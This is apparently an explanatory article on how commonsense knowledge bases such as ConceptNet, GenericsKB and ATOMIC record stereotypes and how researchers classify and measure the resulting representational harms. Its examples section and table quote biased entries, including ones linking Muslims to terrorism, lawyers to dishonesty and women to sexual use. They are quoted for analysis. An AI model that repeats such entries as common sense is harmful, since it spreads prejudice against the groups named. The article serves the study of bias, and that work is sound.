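# Representational harms from biased commonsense knowledge bases in language systems

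## What is a commonsense knowledge base, and how do language systems use one?

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of statements about everyday life, such as "a dog has a tail" or "a knife is used for cutting", stored in a form that software can use. Researchers have built such collections since the 1980s to help programs answer questions, continue stories and hold conversations. Some are graphs, in which each entry links two words or phrases, and others are plain lists of sentences.

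Most entries are mundane, but some record prejudices about people as if they were ordinary facts. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that ConceptNet, the most widely used of the graphs, links "lawyer" to "dishonest", and that GenericsKB, a list of sentences, describes lawyers as a "registered menace to society". Entries like these can do representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed or left out, rather than from how jobs, loans or other resources are distributed. Their practical effect depends a good deal on the kind of collection they are in and how a program reads them.

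### Why anyone wrote the obvious down

Commonsense knowledge bases were first built because people rarely say what everybody knows. ConceptNet's developers, in the project description that ecosyste.ms reproduces, aim to collect what ordinary people know "but usually leave unstated". The philosopher Paul Grice held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. The tutorial *Commonsense resources* uses this rule to explain a 2013 finding by Gordon and Van Durme that murders come up about four times as often as exhaling in the knowledge a program extracts from large bodies of text. They called the effect reporting bias. Writers record what is worth remarking on, so a program that takes frequency in text as a guide to frequency in the world will misjudge how common things are.

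Because language models learn from text, developers expected them to miss everyday facts that people rarely write down. Robyn Speer, who led ConceptNet's development for years, explained in a talk that a language model describes text that is likely, and "Statements that are too obvious are unlikely" (Speer (2020), in *ConceptNet in Context*). Commonsense knowledge bases were built by asking people for these facts directly. Cyc, which began in 1984, had experts write everyday knowledge in formal logic, which was slow and required training. Later projects let untrained people write short phrases in ordinary language, which made collection fast and cheap but meant that the entries came from whoever chose to take part.

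### ConceptNet, GenericsKB and ATOMIC

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a website launched in 1999 at the MIT Media Lab, where volunteers typed in things they thought a computer ought to know. According to Speer, the motive was to build a search engine that would take "my cat is sick" and look for a vet nearby. Hugo Liu turned the volunteers' sentences into a graph, first released in 2004. Each entry is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (dog, HasA, tail). The version described in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) had 36 core relations and over 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases. Some relations, such as UsedFor and PartOf, are specific. RelatedTo is vaguer, recording only that two terms have something to do with each other, and it runs in both directions. The link between "lawyer" and "dishonest" is a RelatedTo link.

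Of ConceptNet's 21 million links, 18.1 million came from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, and many of these are for languages other than English. Other material came from WordNet (a dictionary database compiled by experts), Wikipedia's fact boxes, a public part of Cyc, and online word games designed to collect associations. Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (*GenericsKB*, 2020) counted about 1 million English triples in ConceptNet after setting aside RelatedTo, synonyms and word forms. Speer and colleagues say that much of ConceptNet's character comes from the volunteers and the games. The graph also records where an entry came from. The sample triple on the project's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, states that an example is used for explaining something, and it includes the contributor's user name, the original sentence and a weight of 1.0.

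GenericsKB stores whole sentences. It is named after what linguists call "generics", statements about a kind that don't use "all" or "some", such as "tigers are striped". Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues started with 1.7 billion sentences, nearly all from a 2001 crawl of American university websites, and cut them down to about 3.4 million. They used 27 hand-written rules to remove sentences that began with "a" or "the", contained "he" or "she", or otherwise seemed to depend on their context. Then they trained a classifier on 10,000 sentences that paid workers had marked as useful general truths or not, and used it to score the rest.

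One entry reads "Most trees add one new ring for each year of growth", with a score of 0.35 and the neighbouring sentences from the source page attached. The paper's own list of examples also includes a false statement, "Trees live in cavities or hollows". A smaller edition, GenericsKB-Best, holds 1,020,868 sentences. The developers generated about a quarter of these from ConceptNet, WordNet and a third database, rather than taking them from the web crawl or the other text collections. Mehrabi and colleagues measured bias in this edition, so the two resources they compared are not wholly independent.

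For *ATOMIC*, a knowledge base about events, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) gathered 24,313 short event descriptions from stories, books and other sources. They paid crowd workers to say what probably came before each event, what would follow, how the people involved would feel and what sort of person would act that way. They chose crowd workers over text extraction because of reporting bias. The result is 877,108 if-then triples with nine relations, such as "if PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, then PersonY will feel flattered". Other workers checked a sample and accepted 86.2% of the inferences. Unlike the other two knowledge bases, ATOMIC replaces references to people in its events with "PersonX" and "PersonY". This matters for bias because most events therefore do not name a target group, meaning a group of people whose portrayal someone might want to measure, and the judgements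 of character attach to what a person does.

### Three routes into a language system

To answer a question, a program can pick out the terms in the question and in each candidate answer, fetch the entries that connect them, and pass these to a language model together with the question. Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VisKG-LM*, did this with ConceptNet for CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their language model, RoBERTa-large (2019), scored 68.7% alone and 71.0% when it received the fetched entries as plain text. Their own method, which turns the entries into an image that the model uses in its last layer, reached 75.2%. A knowledge base that is a list of sentences, such as GenericsKB-Best, is simpler to use because a program can search it like any other text. When Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues replaced a general collection of 17 million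 sentences with GenericsKB-Best in an existing question-answering system, the system's accuracy on elementary science questions rose from 66.0% to 67.8%.

Such gains may not mean that the model uses the facts in the graph. Peng and colleagues also tested their system on medical exam questions with a medical graph, which they damaged before training and testing. With every link deleted, accuracy was 42.58%, against 42.66% with the graph intact. The damage had similarly little effect on an earlier competing system. They did not report the same check for ConceptNet, but the result is a reason for caution about how much any single entry affects a system that uses a graph this way.

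The second route is to use the entries as training data. *Reporting and Analysing the Environmental Impact of Language Models* (2024) describes a typical method. For each subject in ConceptNet, the researchers kept the hundred triples with the highest weights, turned them into sentences with simple templates, and added sentences already prepared from ATOMIC, which gave 1,174,267 training sentences. They then trained the model further on questions about why characters in short stories do what they do. Other developers turn triples into quiz questions, with wrong answers taken from elsewhere in the graph. The survey *On the Role of Entity and Event Level Conceptualization in Generalizable Reasoning* (2024) calls training on such questions the most effective way to get a commonsense question-answering model that generalises. Knowledge models, of which COMET is the main example, learn from a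 knowledge base to write new entries. With all these methods, the triples end up dispersed in the model's parameters, so deleting a bad one from ConceptNet doesn't change the model until someone retrains it.

On the third route, developers turn the graph into vectors. Many language programs represent a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, arranged so that related words lie close together. These vectors usually come from text alone, and a procedure called retrofitting then adjusts them to fit a graph. If $\hat{q}_i$ is the original vector for word $i$, retrofitting looks for new vectors $q_i$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

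$$\Psi(Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha_i\lVert q_i-\hat{q}_i\rVert^2+\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises moving a word's vector far from the position learned from text. The second runs over $E$, the set of links in the graph, and penalises distance between linked words, with $\beta_{ij}$ set by the weight of the link. A link between "lawyer" and "dishonest" therefore pulls those two vectors towards each other, whatever the relation is called. Speer and colleagues used a variant of this procedure to build Numberbatch, a ready-made set of vectors that combines ConceptNet with two sets learned from text. Numberbatch scored 56.1% on a set of analogy questions modelled on the American SAT exam, level with the best earlier system and slightly below the average human test-taker. People who download Numberbatch get ConceptNet's associations without seeing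 its triples, although ConceptNet announced that the 2019 release also went through a step meant to reduce stereotypes.

### Where these resources stand in 2026

ConceptNet is still available, but nobody seems to be revising it. The last release on the project's blog is version 5.8, from May 2020. In April 2021 Speer left Luminoso, the company that had hosted the work, promising in a short post that "ConceptNet will continue" and directing readers to another site (Speer (2021), in *ConceptNet blog*). As of September 2024, the latest changes on the project's GitHub account, commonsense, were from January 2023 for the code that builds the graph and July 2022 for Numberbatch. The home page still names Luminoso as the developer. *OpenGloss* (2025), a dictionary written by language models, gives 2021 as the date of version 5.7, which Speer had announced in April 2019.

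Speer's own interests also appear to have shifted. The maintainer of wordfreq, another of Speer's language datasets, stopped updating it and complained in a notice that generative AI was taking over the whole field. Tesio shared the notice with a mailing list in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. The notice does not mention ConceptNet.

Researchers still use ConceptNet. In 2019 its website and programming interface handled over 250,000 queries a day, and Catherine Havasi, one of its founders, counts thousands of academic papers and several companies among its users (Havasi, in *ConceptNet*). *VisKG-LM*, from September 2026, takes its ConceptNet extracts ready-made from a system published in 2022. Much of the graph's current use may come about this way, because the old benchmarks come packaged with it. A few people are still adding to the graph. *Matching Tasks with Industry Groups for Augmenting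 Commonsense Knowledge* (2025) extracted 2,339 triples about what companies in various industries do, where ConceptNet 5.7 had 138. This evidence concerns research use and does not show how many commercial products still depend on the graph.

Large language models have replaced commonsense knowledge bases for most purposes. In November 2018, a system with ConceptNet could still beat OpenAI's first GPT model at choosing the right ending for a short story. A year later, Speer noted that none of the top three systems in a shared task on commonsense questions used any outside knowledge. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the largest language models were close to perfect at completing short stories without help, and adding knowledge to their input made them worse every time. The added knowledge was linguistic information about word senses and names, so the result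 does not transfer directly to ConceptNet's triples. Still, the argument that a model trained on text will miss obvious facts looks much weaker for large models than it did for the small ones of 2019.

When developers do want an outside source, they now often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages from a store of documents and adds them to the model's input. They can also have a model write commonsense statements as needed. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) asked two open models for a statement that would help decide whether one sentence follows from another, and had a third model grade the results. On the easier of two test sets, 64% of the statements from gpt-oss-120b passed, as did 44% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Using every statement raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 76.8% to 79.2% but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 69.5% to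 65.9%. Using only the highly graded statements improved both models' accuracy, and gpt-oss-120b reached 85.3%. However, the grader had seen the correct answers, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a working system would achieve.

Researchers also still use the older resources as templates. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) uses ATOMIC's relation types to specify what to infer about a conversation and has a language model generate the inferences. Some researchers want an entirely new knowledge base. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) acknowledges that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, but notes that this knowledge is mostly implicit. It cites robotics as an example of what is missing, since each project still builds by hand the everyday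 knowledge a robot needs to plan its tasks.

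## Which representational harms can a knowledge base entry do?

If ConceptNet's link between "lawyer" and "dishonest" harms lawyers, it does so by spreading a low opinion of them, not by denying anyone a job or a loan. In a 2017 conference paper, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished this kind of harm, which they called representational, from allocative harm, which occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups. Early lists divided representational harm into stereotyping, denigration, failure of recognition and under-representation.

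Representational and allocative harms can each occur without the other. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the loan but may think less of themselves. Crawford, however, argued in a 2017 keynote that biases in how systems represent people underlie every allocative harm. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) summarises her argument.

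In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. People use language to label groups and to pass on beliefs about them, and those beliefs help to keep some groups below others. The preceding argument can lead researchers to care about stereotypes only because they might lead to discrimination later, and Blodgett and colleagues found signs of this when they surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Papers that named both kinds of harm usually presented the allocative one as a hypothetical later effect, such as a stereotype affecting software that filters job applications.

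They also asked researchers to say which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They found no apparent moral concern behind 32% of the papers. It is hard to say why the lawyer entry is harmful, because lawyers are mostly well paid and well connected, and the long tradition of jokes about their honesty has not obviously hurt them. The same claim about a religious minority would add to a disadvantage its members already face. A study that only counts negative entries gives the two claims equal weight.

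### Later revisions of the list

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) revised the list for image tagging systems, which attach descriptive words to photographs, and named four kinds of harm. A system can stereotype a group, demean it, erase it or reify it. To reify a group is to treat its boundaries as natural and fixed, as a gender classifier with two possible outputs does. Each of these harms damages the standing of the whole group, and so affects all its members rather than the person in the picture.

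Like triples, tags attach a short label to something without much context and imply that the label was worth recording. One of Katzman and colleagues' examples is Google Photos, which tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". The insult came from pairing a word and a picture that were each inoffensive alone. A triple is also a pairing, so a search for offensive words would miss some of the worst entries a knowledge base could hold. In another example, some systems tend to tag men with professions and women with features of their appearance, which perpetuates a stereotype even if every tag is correct. The equivalent in a knowledge base would be a pattern across hundreds of entries, none of them objectionable on its own.

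Chien and Danks collected definitions of representational harm from earlier papers and found that almost all of them describe behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They argue that behaviour is only evidence of the harm, which is a damaging change in what somebody believes, feels or pays attention to. In their case study, ChatGPT is asked for famous football players and lists only men. A girl who reads the list might stop thinking of football as a possible career, and nobody else would see any change.

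Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these effects, including scales for social anxiety and for regret about decisions. Measuring a language system's effects this way would mean questioning people before and after they used it, and perhaps following them for years. Chien and Danks also deny that a negative association is always wrong. A program that associates little schooling with poor creditworthiness may describe the economy accurately, and the description could help someone design better policy. On this account, a negative entry is not necessarily harmful, though whether it belongs in a knowledge base is a separate question.

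The most detailed scheme is in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, by Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research. It starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a series of words, makes a request, and causes effects, such as the salt arriving. Corvi and colleagues apply the same division to the output of language systems. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are things an output does, like making a request. The harm is an effect, which they call the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, meaning that the output strengthens an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

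They define the three acts as follows:

- A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats the trait in question as a mark of genuine membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine".
- A demeaning statement lowers a group by marking it out as different, without making the trait a test of membership.
- An erasing statement ignores or denies differences that matter socially, for instance by claiming that bisexuality does not exist.

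Under these headings they list some three dozen patterns, from slurs to praise that reduces people to a single admirable quality. They treat reification as a consequence of the other three acts, not as a separate one. They designed the scheme for systems that generate text, and note that it would need some adaptation to apply to propositions instead of utterances. A stored triple is closer to a proposition, so using the scheme on a knowledge base is an extrapolation.

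### Overgeneralization and disparity

Mehrabi and colleagues needed harms that a program could count across a whole knowledge base, so they reduced the list to two. Both depend on polarity, meaning whether a statement is positive, negative or neutral about its target group. One is overgeneralization, which means unfairly attributing a good or bad trait to all members of a group. They call the negative form prejudice and the positive form favouritism, and hold that an ideal set of statements about a group would contain neither. In practice, they count every statement about a target group that a classifier marks as positive or negative, whether or not it is about all members.

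Disparity is a difference between groups in either coverage, as when a knowledge base has far fewer statements about Persians than about the British, or polarity, as when its statements about Islam are negative more often than those about Christianity. Mehrabi and colleagues count stereotyping and denigration as overgeneralization, and under-representation and unequal treatment as disparity.

Some reduction of this kind is hard to avoid. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing measures of fairness into five families and found that researchers could use any of them to study any of the four harms. No single measure was definitive, and the choice of measure did not reveal which harm a researcher was studying. They advised using several measures and naming the harm. Laird, Barocas and colleagues did this for automatically written captions in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*,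 using more than one technique for each of five harms. Measuring a longer list of harms is therefore workable, though it takes more effort than running two classifiers over a file.

The reduced scheme is weakest on erasure. Its formal definition covers only groups that appear at least once in the set of statements. The groups come from a list of 329 words for origins, genders, religions and professions, most of which Mehrabi and colleagues took from an earlier dataset. A shortage of entries about a listed group shows up as disparity, but the scheme cannot detect the omission of an unlisted group. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out non-binary people, among others.

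Gaps like these can be large. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge graphs, cites a count of the people in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. About 70% were male and 20% female, fewer than 1% were neither, and the rest had no recorded gender. Wikidata holds facts about particular people and places, so these figures do not apply to ConceptNet. A researcher can compare an encyclopaedic graph's entries with the population, but it is much harder to say how many everyday facts about Persians a commonsense knowledge base should hold.

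Polarity is also a poor guide to whether wording demeans, because several of Corvi and colleagues' patterns need no hostile vocabulary. One of their examples is the claim that a group's members "are just really different from the rest of us", and another is the question of whether two groups aren't basically the same. A tool that looks for negative words would find little to flag in either.

A harmless statement can also receive a negative score. Corvi and colleagues distinguish between mentioning a hierarchy and entrenching it, and they classify the statement that gay people may experience discrimination at work as harmless. Words such as "discrimination" could still give it a negative score. Mehrabi and colleagues' material probably contains such cases. The terms behind the negative scores for "british" include "barking mad", "actual bodily harm" and "accident and emergency", which look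 like dictionary notes on British usage rather than expressions of a low opinion of British people.

The reduced scheme does count favourable stereotypes, such as Mehrabi and colleagues' example, "British people are brilliant". There are good reasons to include them. Corvi and colleagues hold that stereotypes can be positive or neutral as well as negative, and they mention benevolent sexism and the myth of the "model minority", a group that others praise for its success. Chien and Danks add that members of such groups may suffer stress and low self-esteem.

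Not all praise does comparable harm. The model-minority stereotype burdens the people it praises, whereas "British people are brilliant" is more likely to harm people who are not British, if it harms anyone. A plain description such as "nurses help sick people" (an invented example) may also score as positive, and it is hard to see whom it hurts. A total that combines positive and negative statements therefore mixes harmful statements with harmless ones in unknown proportions.

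Disparity has a similar problem, since it depends on some idea of what the groups' scores should be. Equal treatment is a reasonable goal for religions, but less obviously so for professions, a category that here includes prisoners. Kraft and Usbeck report that Mehrabi and colleagues found more favourable statements about nurses, physicians and chief executives, and more unfavourable ones about politicians and prisoners. Few people would want a knowledge base to be equally positive about being a nurse and being in prison. Katzman and colleagues warn that in image tagging, forcing the same distribution of tags on every group can hide the part that group membership plays in people's lives, which is itself a form of erasure.

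### Five published entries

The differences between the schemes are easier to see on actual entries. Mehrabi and colleagues published the five statements in the table. Four come from the knowledge bases, and COMET generated one after training on ConceptNet. They did not publish a score for each statement, so the last column follows from their definitions. The third column applies the categories of Katzman and colleagues and of Corvi and colleagues, who did not discuss these entries.

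| Entry | Origin | Under the longer taxonomies | Under the reduced scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) | ConceptNet | Stereotyping; demeaning, by suggesting immorality | Negative overgeneralization |
| (muslim, Causes, terrorism) | COMET | Stereotyping; demeaning, by suggesting danger | Negative overgeneralization |
| (lady, UsedFor, f—) | ConceptNet | Demeaning, by reducing women to objects for sex | Negative overgeneralization, if the obscenity scores as negative |
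| "Chinese people are very reclusive group of people" | GenericsKB | Stereotyping; demeaning, by setting a group apart | Negative overgeneralization or nothing, depending on how "reclusive" scores |
| (grandmother, CapableOf, forward numerous annoying prayer emails) | ConceptNet | Stereotyping, by age and gender together | Negative overgeneralization |

The reduced scheme puts the entries about lawyers and Muslims in the same category, but Corvi and colleagues give reasons to separate them. They reserve the term "fairness-related" for harms involving hierarchies that shape most people's lives, such as those of race, gender, religion and socioeconomic status. Hierarchies among sports teams or universities matter less in their view, because people usually join such groups by choice and the groups have no history of systematic exclusion. They do not say where professions belong, but lawyers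 fit the second description much better than the first. That would make the example in the 2021 paper's title one of the mildest in the paper.

The relations also differ in strength. RelatedTo is so vague that a link would be true even if the contributor was thinking only of a common joke. It is debatable whether such a link meets Corvi and colleagues' definition of a stereotype, which requires a claim about what members of the group are like. A Causes link is a much stronger claim. The reduced scheme bases polarity on the whole sentence and gives the relation no separate weight.

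Much of the harm in the entry about ladies comes from its relation, UsedFor. The same relation links a knife to cutting, so applying it to a woman treats her as a tool, whatever use the entry names. An invented entry such as (lady, UsedFor, cooking) would still demean women, though it contains no word that a sentiment tool or a list of obscenities would catch.

CapableOf raises a different difficulty. Read literally, the grandmother entry is true of anyone with an email account. It becomes a stereotype only because somebody thought the habit typical enough of grandmothers to record, which is Katzman and colleagues' point about tags. The joke also relies on age. Because the reduced scheme has no category for age, the entry can be labelled as a negative statement about a target word, but not as one about older women. Chien and Danks would ask whether anyone thinks less of their grandmother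 after reading it. That seems doubtful for this entry, but much less doubtful for the one about Muslims.

### When does the harm occur?

Mehrabi and colleagues speak of quantifying representational harms in the knowledge bases themselves, as though a triple can do harm even if no program uses it for years and most people never see it. This view is defensible because storing an entry in ConceptNet or GenericsKB publishes it. Anyone can look up "lawyer" on ConceptNet's public website, and GenericsKB is free to download. The volunteer who typed the original sentence was also saying something about lawyers, regardless of what later happened to the sentence.

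Corvi and colleagues place the harm later, arguing that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched at the moment a system produces an output that represents it. Changes in what people believe or feel may come at the same moment or afterwards. They also argue that, because a language system has no intentions, the meaning of its output depends on how a person interprets it. An unread triple is therefore a puzzle for their theory, because it represents the hierarchy but nobody interprets it. The same problem arises when COMET generates the statement that Muslims cause terrorism and another program uses it without showing it to anyone.

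Word vectors are even less like utterances. Once retrofitting has moved the vectors for "lawyer" and "dishonest" closer together, no sentence about lawyers remains. If those vectors lead a system to write a story about a crooked lawyer, the story can do representational harm. A system that uses them to rank job applicants may do allocative harm without producing a sentence. Corvi and colleagues call this enacting a hierarchy, which they distinguish from entrenching one.

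Chien and Danks argue that an entry does no harm until it affects someone's mind, for example by making a reader trust lawyers less or a lawyer feel insulted. On this view, a count of biased entries measures, at most, how much harmful material is available. Mehrabi and colleagues went beyond counting by examining text that two models generated with ConceptNet's help. They also asked crowd workers to judge whether statements were favourable, prejudiced or neutral, but did not test whether reading the statements changed what anyone thought.

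The most useful way to combine these views is probably to treat a stored entry as a hazard. How much harm it does depends on how many people encounter it and how it affects them. People who browse ConceptNet directly can be harmed just by reading the entry. The prejudice reaches everyone else only if a system passes it on, so a single entry can reach many readers or none.

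## How do prejudices get recorded as common sense?

Prejudices enter ConceptNet and GenericsKB unintentionally, through the people who write the statements, the habits of written language, the software that collects sentences and the developers' decisions about what an entry can look like. Grammar is a further cause, because commonsense knowledge bases collect generics, and a generic such as "lawyers are dishonest" is easy to accept and hard to refute.

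The evidence for these causes is uneven. Researchers have found reporting bias and the looseness of generics in collections of everyday knowledge, but most tests of contributors and extraction software concern encyclopaedic graphs, which describe particular people and places. Examples are Wikidata and DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia. The survey by Kraft and Usbeck mostly covers graphs of this kind, as Kraft also notes in a later dissertation.

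### Contributors and their beliefs

Volunteers for Open Mind Common Sense decided for themselves what counted as common sense. ConceptNet's entry about grandmothers who forward annoying prayer emails reads like one person's complaint about their own inbox. GenericsKB includes sentences by web authors who didn't know they were contributing to it. Whoever wrote its entry calling lawyers a "registered menace to society" was presumably joking or venting.

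Even people who try to be factual may disagree about the facts. In *Implicit Bias in Crowdsourced Knowledge Graphs*, Demartini (2019) asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain. According to Kraft and Usbeck, the workers gave different answers and had widely different ideas of what counts as true. Kraft and Usbeck attribute this partly to the media people follow and the debates around them, not just to unconscious bias.

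The Catalonia question is the kind that Wikidata editors have to settle, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a commonsense collection. But if people disagree about a question that a constitution answers, they are unlikely to agree about whether lawyers are honest. Demartini could also see the disagreement because many people answered the same question, whereas a triple written by one person gives no sign of whether others would disagree.

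Who contributes also matters. Kraft and Usbeck report that most Wikipedia authors are white men and that women face a higher barrier to getting a biography there. The backgrounds of ConceptNet's contributors are harder to check because user names contain little information about the people using them.

### The unusual gets written down

In 2006, American motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and aeroplanes 83 times. Yet *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, by Gordon and Van Durme, found more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes in counts from about a trillion words of web text. The phrase "was late" also appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time" in descriptions of people. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world, made this imbalance far worse. It produced the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times, and the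 claim that a person may be on time only 14 times.

Gordon and Van Durme argue that writers leave out what everyone already knows and choose subjects that people find interesting. A lawyer who looks after a client's money properly is unlikely to be written about, just like a plane that lands safely. Writers can also overreport good outcomes. "Won the race" appears six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Reporting bias could therefore produce favourable stereotypes as well as hostile ones. This is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because none of these counts concerns a target group.

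Asking people directly only partly solves the problem it was meant to solve. Gordon and Van Durme quote Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, as saying that the system once inferred that "everyone born before 1900 was famous". The experts who wrote its entries had included only famous people from earlier times. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) similarly observes that commonsense collections, and human associations in general, mix typical facts, such as that lions drink water, with striking but untypical ones, such as that lions attack humans.

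People who know about something only second-hand can come to believe a distorted account of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals are consistent with the inadequate information in what sighted people say. A contributor who has never met a Muslim or a Persian may be in a similar position when writing about them, though that research did not test beliefs about social groups.

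### Errors in automatic extraction

A program that builds a graph from text usually has to recognise names and then work out how the named things are related. Researchers have found gender differences at both steps.

In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) tested five widely used name taggers on American baby names from 1880 to 2018. They put each name into simple sentences such as "Charlotte is a person" and checked whether the tagger recognised a person. The taggers missed female names more often in nearly every comparison. They almost always took Charlotte, one of the ten most popular girls' names of 2018, for a place. A likely reason is that female names were underrepresented in the training data. They made up 62% of the different names in the census data, but only 42% of those in two standard training sets.

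Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, collected about 45,000 Wikipedia sentences that state a person's spouse, occupation, birth date or birthplace. They trained eight versions of a system to extract these relations and compared its accuracy on articles about men and about women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored between 0.024 and 0.041 higher for men on marriage. Gaps for the other relations were smaller and sometimes favoured women. These differences are modest for a system that scored around 0.9 overall. Gaut and colleagues also warn that the model may not be the cause, because Wikipedia's contributors write about men and women differently.

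Both studies describe ways that an encyclopaedic graph could end up missing facts about individual women. They explain much less about ConceptNet or GenericsKB, because the entries there are mostly about kinds of people and things, such as nurses. A tagger that mistakes the name Charlotte for a city would have little effect on those entries.

Losing a negation is probably a more serious error for a commonsense collection. Knext extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the reverse 126 times. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that it may have missed phrases such as "it is not the case that", or that some of its source texts may have been inaccurate or fanciful. Missing a negation could also turn a defence of lawyers into an accusation against them.

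### What the design allows people to say

Developers decide which relations and categories a knowledge graph can contain, and these decisions can build in a point of view. Kraft and Usbeck cite decisions about how many people a person can be married to and whether someone counts as a terrorist or a protester. In one medical case they describe, gaps in the categories led to under-reporting of incidents involving race. Their examples come from encyclopaedic and specialist systems.

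Comparable studies of commonsense graphs do not seem to exist, but anyone can inspect the graphs' designs. Open Mind Common Sense gave volunteers sentence patterns to complete. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* quotes one that begins "Something that might happen while analyzing something is", which a volunteer completed with "education". A blank encourages people to answer even when there is no sensible answer. For ATOMIC, workers describe what sort of person would do a given thing, so it collects judgements of character by design.

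ConceptNet also has no relation for what people say about something. A volunteer who knows that lawyers have a reputation for dishonesty but does not share that opinion can record the reputation only as a vague association or as a fact about lawyers. ConceptNet's set of relations probably blurs stereotype and fact more than any single contributor does.

### Why "lawyers are dishonest" is hard to refute

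One honest lawyer disproves "all lawyers are dishonest", and a survey could disprove "most lawyers are dishonest". But "lawyers are dishonest" doesn't specify how many. If someone objects that their own lawyer is honest, the speaker can reply that there are exceptions and go on believing the generalization.

This tolerance of exceptions is normal for generics. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, point out that "insects have six legs" holds for almost all insects, whereas fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry malaria. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" all the same. Linguists usually distinguish several kinds of generic:

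- Majority generics, such as "ravens are black", hold for most members of the kind.
- Minority generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", describe something characteristic that only some members do.
- Striking generics, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", describe something dangerous or appalling, and can seem acceptable when very few members have the trait.

Hostile stereotypes often resemble the sentence "mosquitoes carry malaria". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics express a basic way of generalising that people use before they think about statistics. It picks out what seems characteristic, distinctive or striking, so a few alarming cases can be enough for people to accept a generic. Rachel Sterken, another philosopher, holds that striking generics are false. The two accounts disagree about whether such sentences are true, but both imply that people will keep accepting them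 on thin evidence.

Listeners take a generic sentence, such as "lawyers are crooked", to mean more than the speaker had grounds to claim. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) showed this with invented animals. People accepted a generic when only a modest share of the animals had the trait, but people told only the generic assumed that nearly all of them had it. Leslie and two colleagues found that people often agree even to "all ducks lay eggs", although no male duck does. A contributor who has met two crooked lawyers can therefore write a sentence that a reader applies to the whole profession.

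Generics can also change how people think about the group itself. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) introduced young children and adults to an invented group of people called Zarpies. Those who heard generics about Zarpies were more likely than those who heard the same information about individuals to come to see Zarpies as a distinct kind of person with a shared inner nature, a belief psychologists call essentialism. Parents led to hold this belief used more generics when they talked to their children about Zarpies, so the belief and the generics can reinforce each other. None of these experiments used a knowledge base, but they used the kind of sentence that GenericsKB was built to collect.

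### How language models read a generic

Language models also have to settle how much a generic claims. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested this by placing "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and measuring how well the rest of the sentence then fitted. For each quantifier $q$, they calculated the model's average surprise at the words after the verb, and chose the quantifier with the lowest value:

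$$q^{*}=\arg\min_{q}\left[-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log p_\theta(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of positions after the verb, and $p_\theta(t_i\mid t_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each word or piece of a word, given everything before it. If "stripes" is most predictable after "all tigers have", the method treats "tigers have stripes" as implicitly meaning "all tigers have stripes".

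They applied the method to three open models from Mistral and to two collections of sentences. The first was a new set of 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit. In its generics, "all" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. The second was a large part of GenericsKB, a collection of supposed general truths. With the largest model, "some" fitted best for 23% of the generics tested from it. By this measure, nearly a quarter of those generics make only a weak claim, and nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the rest.

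Statements in GenericsKB with explicit quantifiers are not much safer than those without. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that one of its first entries with "some" is "Some aardvarks dig holes", although "most" or "all" would be more natural.

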